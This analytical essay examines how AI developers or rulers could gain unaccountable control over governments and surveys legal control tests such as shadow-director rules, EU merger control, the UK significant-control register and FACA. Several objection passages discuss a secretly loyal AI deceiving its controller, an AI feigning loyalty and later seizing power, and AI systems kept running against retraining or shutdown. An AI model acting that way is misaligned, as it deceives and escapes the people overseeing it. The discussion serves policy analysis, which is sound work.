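Jiang, Xi and Xie found that incumbents gained power after their predecessors died, but AI might let a person's influence continue after death. 80,000 Hours suggests that a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values permanently, since the systems would not die and could keep carrying out his instructions.

AI systems could preserve a ruler's influence after his death only if somebody kept the machines running and the living could not retrain them or switch them off. A ruler who made his systems refuse all changes would also be unable to correct a mistake in them. An heir who could change the systems would become the new controller, much as Piero de' Medici took over from Cosimo. There is no direct evidence about any of this. Deng Xiaoping's choice of Hu Jintao as a future leader outlasted him only because living people insisted on it.

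### Objections

#### Competition will spread the technology

If many developers sell similar systems, no single developer can control the advice a government receives. Customers could also use one company's AI to check another's. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, asked why people would not use their own AI to resist a takeover.

Davidson replied that their AI might be worse, or might lack the means to act. An independent system could tell people that the government's robot army was obeying unlawful orders, but it could not give the robots different orders. Forethought adds that the companies are unlikely to share their most powerful capabilities, such as military research and advanced hacking, and that the delay between internal use and public release will matter more if progress accelerates.

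Competition among AI suppliers also does little to limit their influence on matters where they all agree. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that even if every political campaign had equal access to persuasive AI, the companies that built it could decide which positions it would argue for. If five rival developers all opposed a new tax on computing power, an official could consult all five models and still not hear the best case for the tax.

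#### The state has the police and the army

A government can arrest an AI company's executives, seize its buildings and cut off its electricity. The hardware is easy to find because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Barnett estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

He also explains why coercion may become less effective. A finished model can run on a handful of chips, and no government can reliably verify that a company has deleted every copy. This is a serious problem for stopping the development of dangerous AI, which is his subject, but it matters less here. A controller who wants hundreds of millions of AI workers to run an economy needs enormous data centres, and a government could shut those down even if a few copies of the model survived elsewhere.

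But the government has to be willing to act. The president in the Apex story has the legal power to block the merger but decides not to because of a forecast. If the threat comes from a head of state, the police and army answer to the person they would need to stop. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power.

#### The AI may not obey

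Filan argued that an executive who created a secretly loyal AI would have reason to fear it, because a system able to deceive everyone else on his behalf might be deceiving him too. If he thought there was a one-in-twenty chance of this, he might prefer to keep his comfortable life.

Davidson was not convinced, because the company could use more advanced tests on its own systems than outsiders could, so it might fool the outsiders and still have good reason to trust the AI. It would also probably have decided already that the model was safe enough to sell. He conceded that someone planning a coup would want to spread the AI faster and further than a cautious company would, and that fear of losing control of the AI would discourage this.

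An executive can also be wrong about an AI's loyalty. Forethought notes that a coup might succeed with an AI that only appeared loyal, and that the AI might later take power for itself. Its disobedience would then ruin the plotter without helping anyone else. The objection that an AI might disobey its controllers is more reassuring if the AI's faults are obvious, because officials would be reluctant to rely on an adviser that kept making strange mistakes.

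#### The first to gain influence may lose it

Early leaders often lose their position. Other developers may catch up with Apex, its investors may dismiss its executives, or the government may take over the company. Forethought replies that a leading developer could make a temporary advantage last by buying up chips, lobbying for rules that hamper its competitors, or even sabotaging them. There is little evidence for either view, because no AI developer has yet had a lead that large.

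The historical cases support the objection for individuals. Florence expelled Cosimo's great-grandson, and Xi Jinping ended the influence of the elders who had followed Deng's example. The cases give less reason to expect power to return to the public. The nawab's authority over Bengal's revenue passed to the East India Company in 1765, and the Board of Control began supervising the Company's political affairs in 1784. The board answered to ministers in London, and Bengalis had no vote in choosing them.

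## Laws that attach duties to control instead of office

Company law has long had to deal with people who run a business while someone else holds the title, and it does so with control tests. These tests are based on a person's control over a particular organisation, whereas anti-oligarch laws list people for their wealth and general influence. Nearly all control tests concern companies. Public law has some rules for advisers and lobbyists who hold no office, but those rules mostly require disclosure.

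### Shadow directors

Section 251 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as someone on whose directions or instructions a company's directors "are accustomed to act". "Accustomed" requires a pattern, so obeying a single order is not enough. A person does not become a shadow director merely because the board follows their professional advice, which protects solicitors and accountants. There is also an exception for guidance from government ministers.

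Since 2015 the general duties of directors have also applied to shadow directors, according to ICAEW's *Shadow directors must face up to risks*. Courts can disqualify shadow directors from running companies. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell*, the Court of Appeal found that two "consultants" to a failed travel company had been shadow directors. It held that they did not need complete control of the board, and that even advice could count as a direction if the directors habitually followed it.

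A related rule covers de facto directors, who do a director's job without being appointed. ICAEW's *Dangers of acting as a de facto or shadow director* lists signs of this, including being the only signatory on the company's bank account or negotiating on the board's behalf. The Insolvency Service tried to disqualify Camila Batmanghelidjh, the former chief executive of a collapsed charity, arguing that she had acted as a director without the title. The High Court rejected the case in 2021. Running an organisation day to day is not the same as directing its board. Witney's *Duties owed by shadow directors* concludes that it is "quite hard" to become a shadow director.

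### "Decisive influence" in EU merger control

A company that gains control of another large business must notify the European Commission before completing the deal. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004) defines control as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" through rights, contracts or any other means. According to the European Commission's *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2008), that possibility must be real, but the Commission doesn't have to show that the buyer has used it. It can also identify who controls a front company from evidence such as who financed the purchase and who is related to whom.

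The test can cover a minority shareholder, as it did after Electrabel, a Belgian electricity company, bought into the French producer Compagnie Nationale du Rhône in December 2003. Electrabel held 49.95% of the capital and 47.92% of the votes, according to Agence Europe's *Court confirms 2009 fine on Electrabel* (2012). It therefore had a majority at any meeting where turnout was below about 95.8% of all votes, twice its own share, and the other shares were widely dispersed. Mondaq's *EU General Court upholds €20 million fine imposed on Electrabel* adds that Electrabel was the only industrial shareholder and had taken over a role in running the power plants and selling their electricity.

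Electrabel did not ask the Commission whether it had gained control of Compagnie Nationale du Rhône until August 2007. The Commission fined it €20 million in 2009, although Electrabel had come forward voluntarily and the purchase raised no competition problem (EUbusiness, *Commission fine for Electrabel for implementing acquisition of Compagnie Nationale du Rhône*, 2009). The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2012.

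Dependence on a supplier seldom meets this test. The Commission accepts that very important long-term supply agreements can confer control, but only in exceptional circumstances and alongside structural links between the businesses. An ordinary IT outsourcing contract does not count as a takeover, even if the supplier directs some of the customer's staff.

American merger-filing rules are more mechanical. A lawyer's letter published by the FTC records an official's view that a company with 40% of another's voting shares did not control it, although it did under the law of the companies' home country.

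### The UK register of people with significant control

Most British companies must tell Companies House, the public registry, who their "people with significant control" are. HSF Kramer's *Draft updated statutory guidance on the PSC regime* explains that a person qualifies by meeting any one of five tests. The simplest is a shareholding above 25%. The fourth covers anyone who has, or actually exercises, "significant influence or control" over the company, and the fifth extends this to people with such influence or control over a trust or firm that controls the company. Someone who owns no shares can therefore end up on the register because of a contract, according to ICAEW's *Register of persons with significant control*.

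The government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of significant influence or control over companies* gives principles and examples instead of a complete definition. One example in the 2017 edition was a founder who had sold most of his shares but whose recommendations the majority shareholders nearly always followed. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new PSC regime for companies* cites another example, a person whose relationships with a company together indicate control even though no single one might. The government replaced the 2017 edition in 2026, mainly to reflect changes in the rules for the register of people with significant control.

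People on the register must verify their identity, and breaking the rules can be a crime. Registration lets the public see who has control but does not limit how that person may use it. Lawyers also expect the influence test to apply only in limited circumstances, according to RPC's *Guide to people with significant control*.

### Control in US securities law

The US Securities and Exchange Commission defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, by contract or otherwise. Under section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, someone who controls a company that breaks securities law is liable along with it, unless they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. In 2003, the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that investors in America West Airlines had alleged enough to proceed with claims against two of its shareholders,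 Continental Airlines and the investment firm TPG, as controlling persons. The court did not decide whether the two had actually controlled the airline.

How much influence amounts to control is disputed in company law too. *How to Evaluate Non Majority Control Part II* (Laster, 2026) describes two schools of thought among judges in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered. The formal school asked whether a shareholder controlled the board, gave little weight to anything but votes, and in practice required at least 35% of them. The functional school asked whether the shareholder controlled the company's conduct, and also counted other sources of influence.

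In 2024 a Delaware judge found that Elon Musk had controlled Tesla, at least when it set his pay, with about 22% of the votes. She relied partly on his ties to directors and his importance to the company. The state's supreme court restored the pay package in December 2025. Under a Delaware statute passed earlier that year, a shareholder without a majority counts as a controller only if they have at least a third of the votes as well as managerial power. This makes the law more predictable, but it exempts anyone whose influence comes mainly from loyalty or reputation.

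### Advisory committees and the First Lady

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972 to regulate outside groups that advise the executive branch. A committee covered by the Act must have a balanced membership, file a charter, announce its meetings, hold them in public, keep minutes and release its papers unless an exemption applies. A committee made up entirely of full-time federal officers or employees is exempt.

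In January 1993 President Bill Clinton named his wife, Hillary Clinton, to chair a task force on health care reform whose other members were all officials. Doctors and other groups sued to attend its meetings, arguing that the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) applied because she was a private citizen. A trial judge largely agreed, since nobody had appointed her to the civil service.

The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in June in *Association of American Physicians & Surgeons, Inc. v. Clinton*. Judge Laurence Silberman pointed to a statute that pays for staff to help a president's spouse assist the president. He took it to suggest that Congress saw the spouse as a de facto officer or employee. He also thought it odd that the task force would be exempt if Hillary Clinton's chief of staff sat on it, but not if she did. Because the question was close and applying FACA to a group so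 near the president might be unconstitutional, the court read the exemption to include her. It expressed no view on her status under any other law.

The ruling treated a person who held no office as an official, which reduced scrutiny by letting the task force meet in private. Whether the public benefits from treating such a person as an official therefore depends on which rules apply to officials.

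The court was stricter about the large working group beneath the task force, which included about 40 special government employees, the status Musk later held at DOGE. Silberman doubted that such temporary staff were "full-time", because an agency could otherwise avoid FACA by hiring ten private citizens for two days. Consultants would count as members if their role was "functionally indistinguishable" from other members' roles. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to examine the facts.

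This became known as the de facto membership doctrine. Fletcher (2019), in *Cheney v. United States District Court*, calls it a judicial creation because the statute does not say what it means for a committee to be "composed" of officials. Campaign groups used the doctrine against Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, alleging that private citizens had in effect been members. In *In re Cheney*, appeals judge Randolph argued that applying FACA to committees that advise the president was unconstitutional. In 2005 the full D.C. Circuit narrowed the test, so outsiders now count as members only if the president has given them a vote or, where the committee decides by consensus, a veto.

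FACA also covers only groups. Silberman described the typical committee as having an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose. The act would not cover a single friend who edits a president's speeches, as Choi Soon-sil did for Park Geun-hye.

### Lobbyists and foreign agents

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbyists or their employers to report their clients, the issues they raise, the agencies or houses of Congress they contact and roughly how much money is involved. They do not have to name the officials they met or report what they asked for. Someone who spends less than a fifth of their time lobbying for a client need not register as a lobbyist, so a chief executive can occasionally call a cabinet-level official without registering. The Act also exempts speeches, articles and communications required by a federal contract. Britain's statutory register is narrower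 because it covers consultants who lobby for others but not a company's own staff.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act is closer to a control test, because it applies to people who engage in political activities in the United States at the request, or under the direction or control, of a foreign government, political party, company or individual. They must disclose the relationship, their activities and their payments. The Act exempts some commercial work and many lobbyists who represent foreign companies and already register under the lobbying law.

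Neither law would have revealed much about the most powerful people in the earlier cases. A lobbying register records attempts to persuade officials, but not who owes whom a job or what would happen if a supplier stopped supplying. Morgan had no need to lobby the Treasury in 1907, because it depended on him. Voters who read that a company spent $2 million lobbying on AI rules likewise can't tell from that whether it got any of them changed.

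### Who controls the AI developers

A controller can direct an AI developer through votes, the right to appoint its board, or the loyalty of people the company cannot do without.

Founders often keep control by giving their own shares extra votes. If a founder owns a fraction $e$ of the shares and each carries $k$ times as many votes as anyone else's, the founder's share of the votes is

$$v=\frac{ke}{ke+(1-e)}.$$

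If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs only one-eleventh of the equity, just over 9%, to hold half the votes. Google's founders adopted ten-vote shares in 2004, according to Fair Observer's *The End of the Negotiation* (2026), an opinion article critical of the industry. Mark Zuckerberg has also kept a majority of the votes at Facebook, now Meta, with a much smaller share of the equity. The article puts Musk's stake in SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI in 2026, at roughly 79% of the votes and 40% of the equity. On those figures, each of his shares carries on average about 5.6 times as many votes as the others, and the other shareholders could not remove him even if they all voted together.

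OpenAI and Anthropic were designed to prevent that kind of control. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, though it kept only about 26% of the equity. In 2023, Anthropic created a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and would eventually choose most of its board. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent.

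Formal control can also fail when a board tries to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, a major investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. By the counterfactual test, Altman and his supporters had decisive influence over who ran the company, although the board had the legal right to choose. A register of only votes and appointment rights would have listed the board and omitted Altman and his supporters.

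### What the AI statutes require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties from January 2027.

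These laws already apply to companies that hold no public office, but the duties depend mainly on a model's capabilities and the developer's size, not on how much a government relies on either. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage from causes such as weapons and cyberattacks. It would not cover a developer quietly gaining a say over public appointments.

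The EU law covers more forms of political influence. It bans some manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and it classes systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk. The high-risk duties, which include human oversight, have been delayed until December 2027. Because they depend on a system's intended use, a general drafting tool would not be covered merely because it favoured its maker. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that the Act's focus on particular uses leaves concentrated power further up the supply chain "comparatively underexamined". They also note that agencies increasingly use AI to make policy, while the rules on delegating power and giving reasons are still based on the assumption that a human official decides.

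### A ministry that nearly always accepts the draft

Suppose a company's AI system drafts 900 of the 1,000 decisions a ministry makes each year, and officials sign 873 of those drafts (97%) without changes. The company's head holds most of its voting rights and has no public office.

| Rule | Does it catch the company's head? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow director | No, because a ministry is not a company. A similar rule for ministries might. | Officials habitually follow the head's directions, and the drafts are more than professional advice |
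| EU merger control | No, because a ministry is not a business and a supply contract is seldom enough | A lasting power over management, with structural links |
| UK control register | Yes, as the controller of the company but not of the ministry | Votes, appointment rights or actual influence |
| US securities law | Only if the company breaks securities law | Power over the company's management and policies |
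| Advisory committee law | Probably not, because software is not a committee | Company staff advise as part of a group and have a vote or veto |
| Lobbying register | Not for drafts supplied under the contract | Other contacts with officials that meet the thresholds |
| EU AI Act | Not the head personally, but the company and ministry may have duties | The system is intended for a use on the high-risk list |

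The Appointments Clause would not help much either, since properly appointed officials sign every decision.

Officials may accept 97% of the company's drafts simply because the drafts are good, so the acceptance rate is weak evidence of the company's influence. To test whether the company's slant changes decisions, the ministry could take 200 decisions that affect the company's interests and give officials the company's draft for a random half and an independent system's draft for the rest. If officials favoured the company in 70 of the 100 decisions made with its drafts but only 40 of the other 100, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance, its drafts would have changed about 30 decisions in every 100.

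Such a result would show the system's influence but not the head's, because the bias might be accidental. To attribute it to the head, investigators would need instructions, training records or messages showing that the head wanted the bias, or knew about it and left it in place. They would also need to know what the ministry stood to lose by switching to another supplier.

Regulating anyone whose recommendations a ministry accepts more than, say, 90% of the time could avoid these difficulties, but it would also cover a vaccine committee whose advice is usually right and a trade union's expert on mine safety. Officials might reject some good advice to keep an adviser below the threshold. Charities and academics might stop offering advice if each success brought them closer to a legal duty. Witney reports a similar concern in company law, that wider duties would make lenders and large shareholders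 wary of accidentally becoming shadow directors. Silberman thought it absurd to apply FACA every time a president informally asks two private citizens for advice.

Persuasion is also protected speech in many countries, so a law that imposed duties on people for being persuasive would probably fail in American courts. A rule limited to suppliers whose systems draft official decisions under a government contract would be easier to defend. Such a rule could require the supplier to keep every version of the model, let independent testers compare its drafts with others, and disclose who can order changes to it. A ministry could write those terms into its next contract without waiting for a statute, provided it had another supplier to turn to if the company refused. The terms would not cover officials who consult a chatbot on their own.
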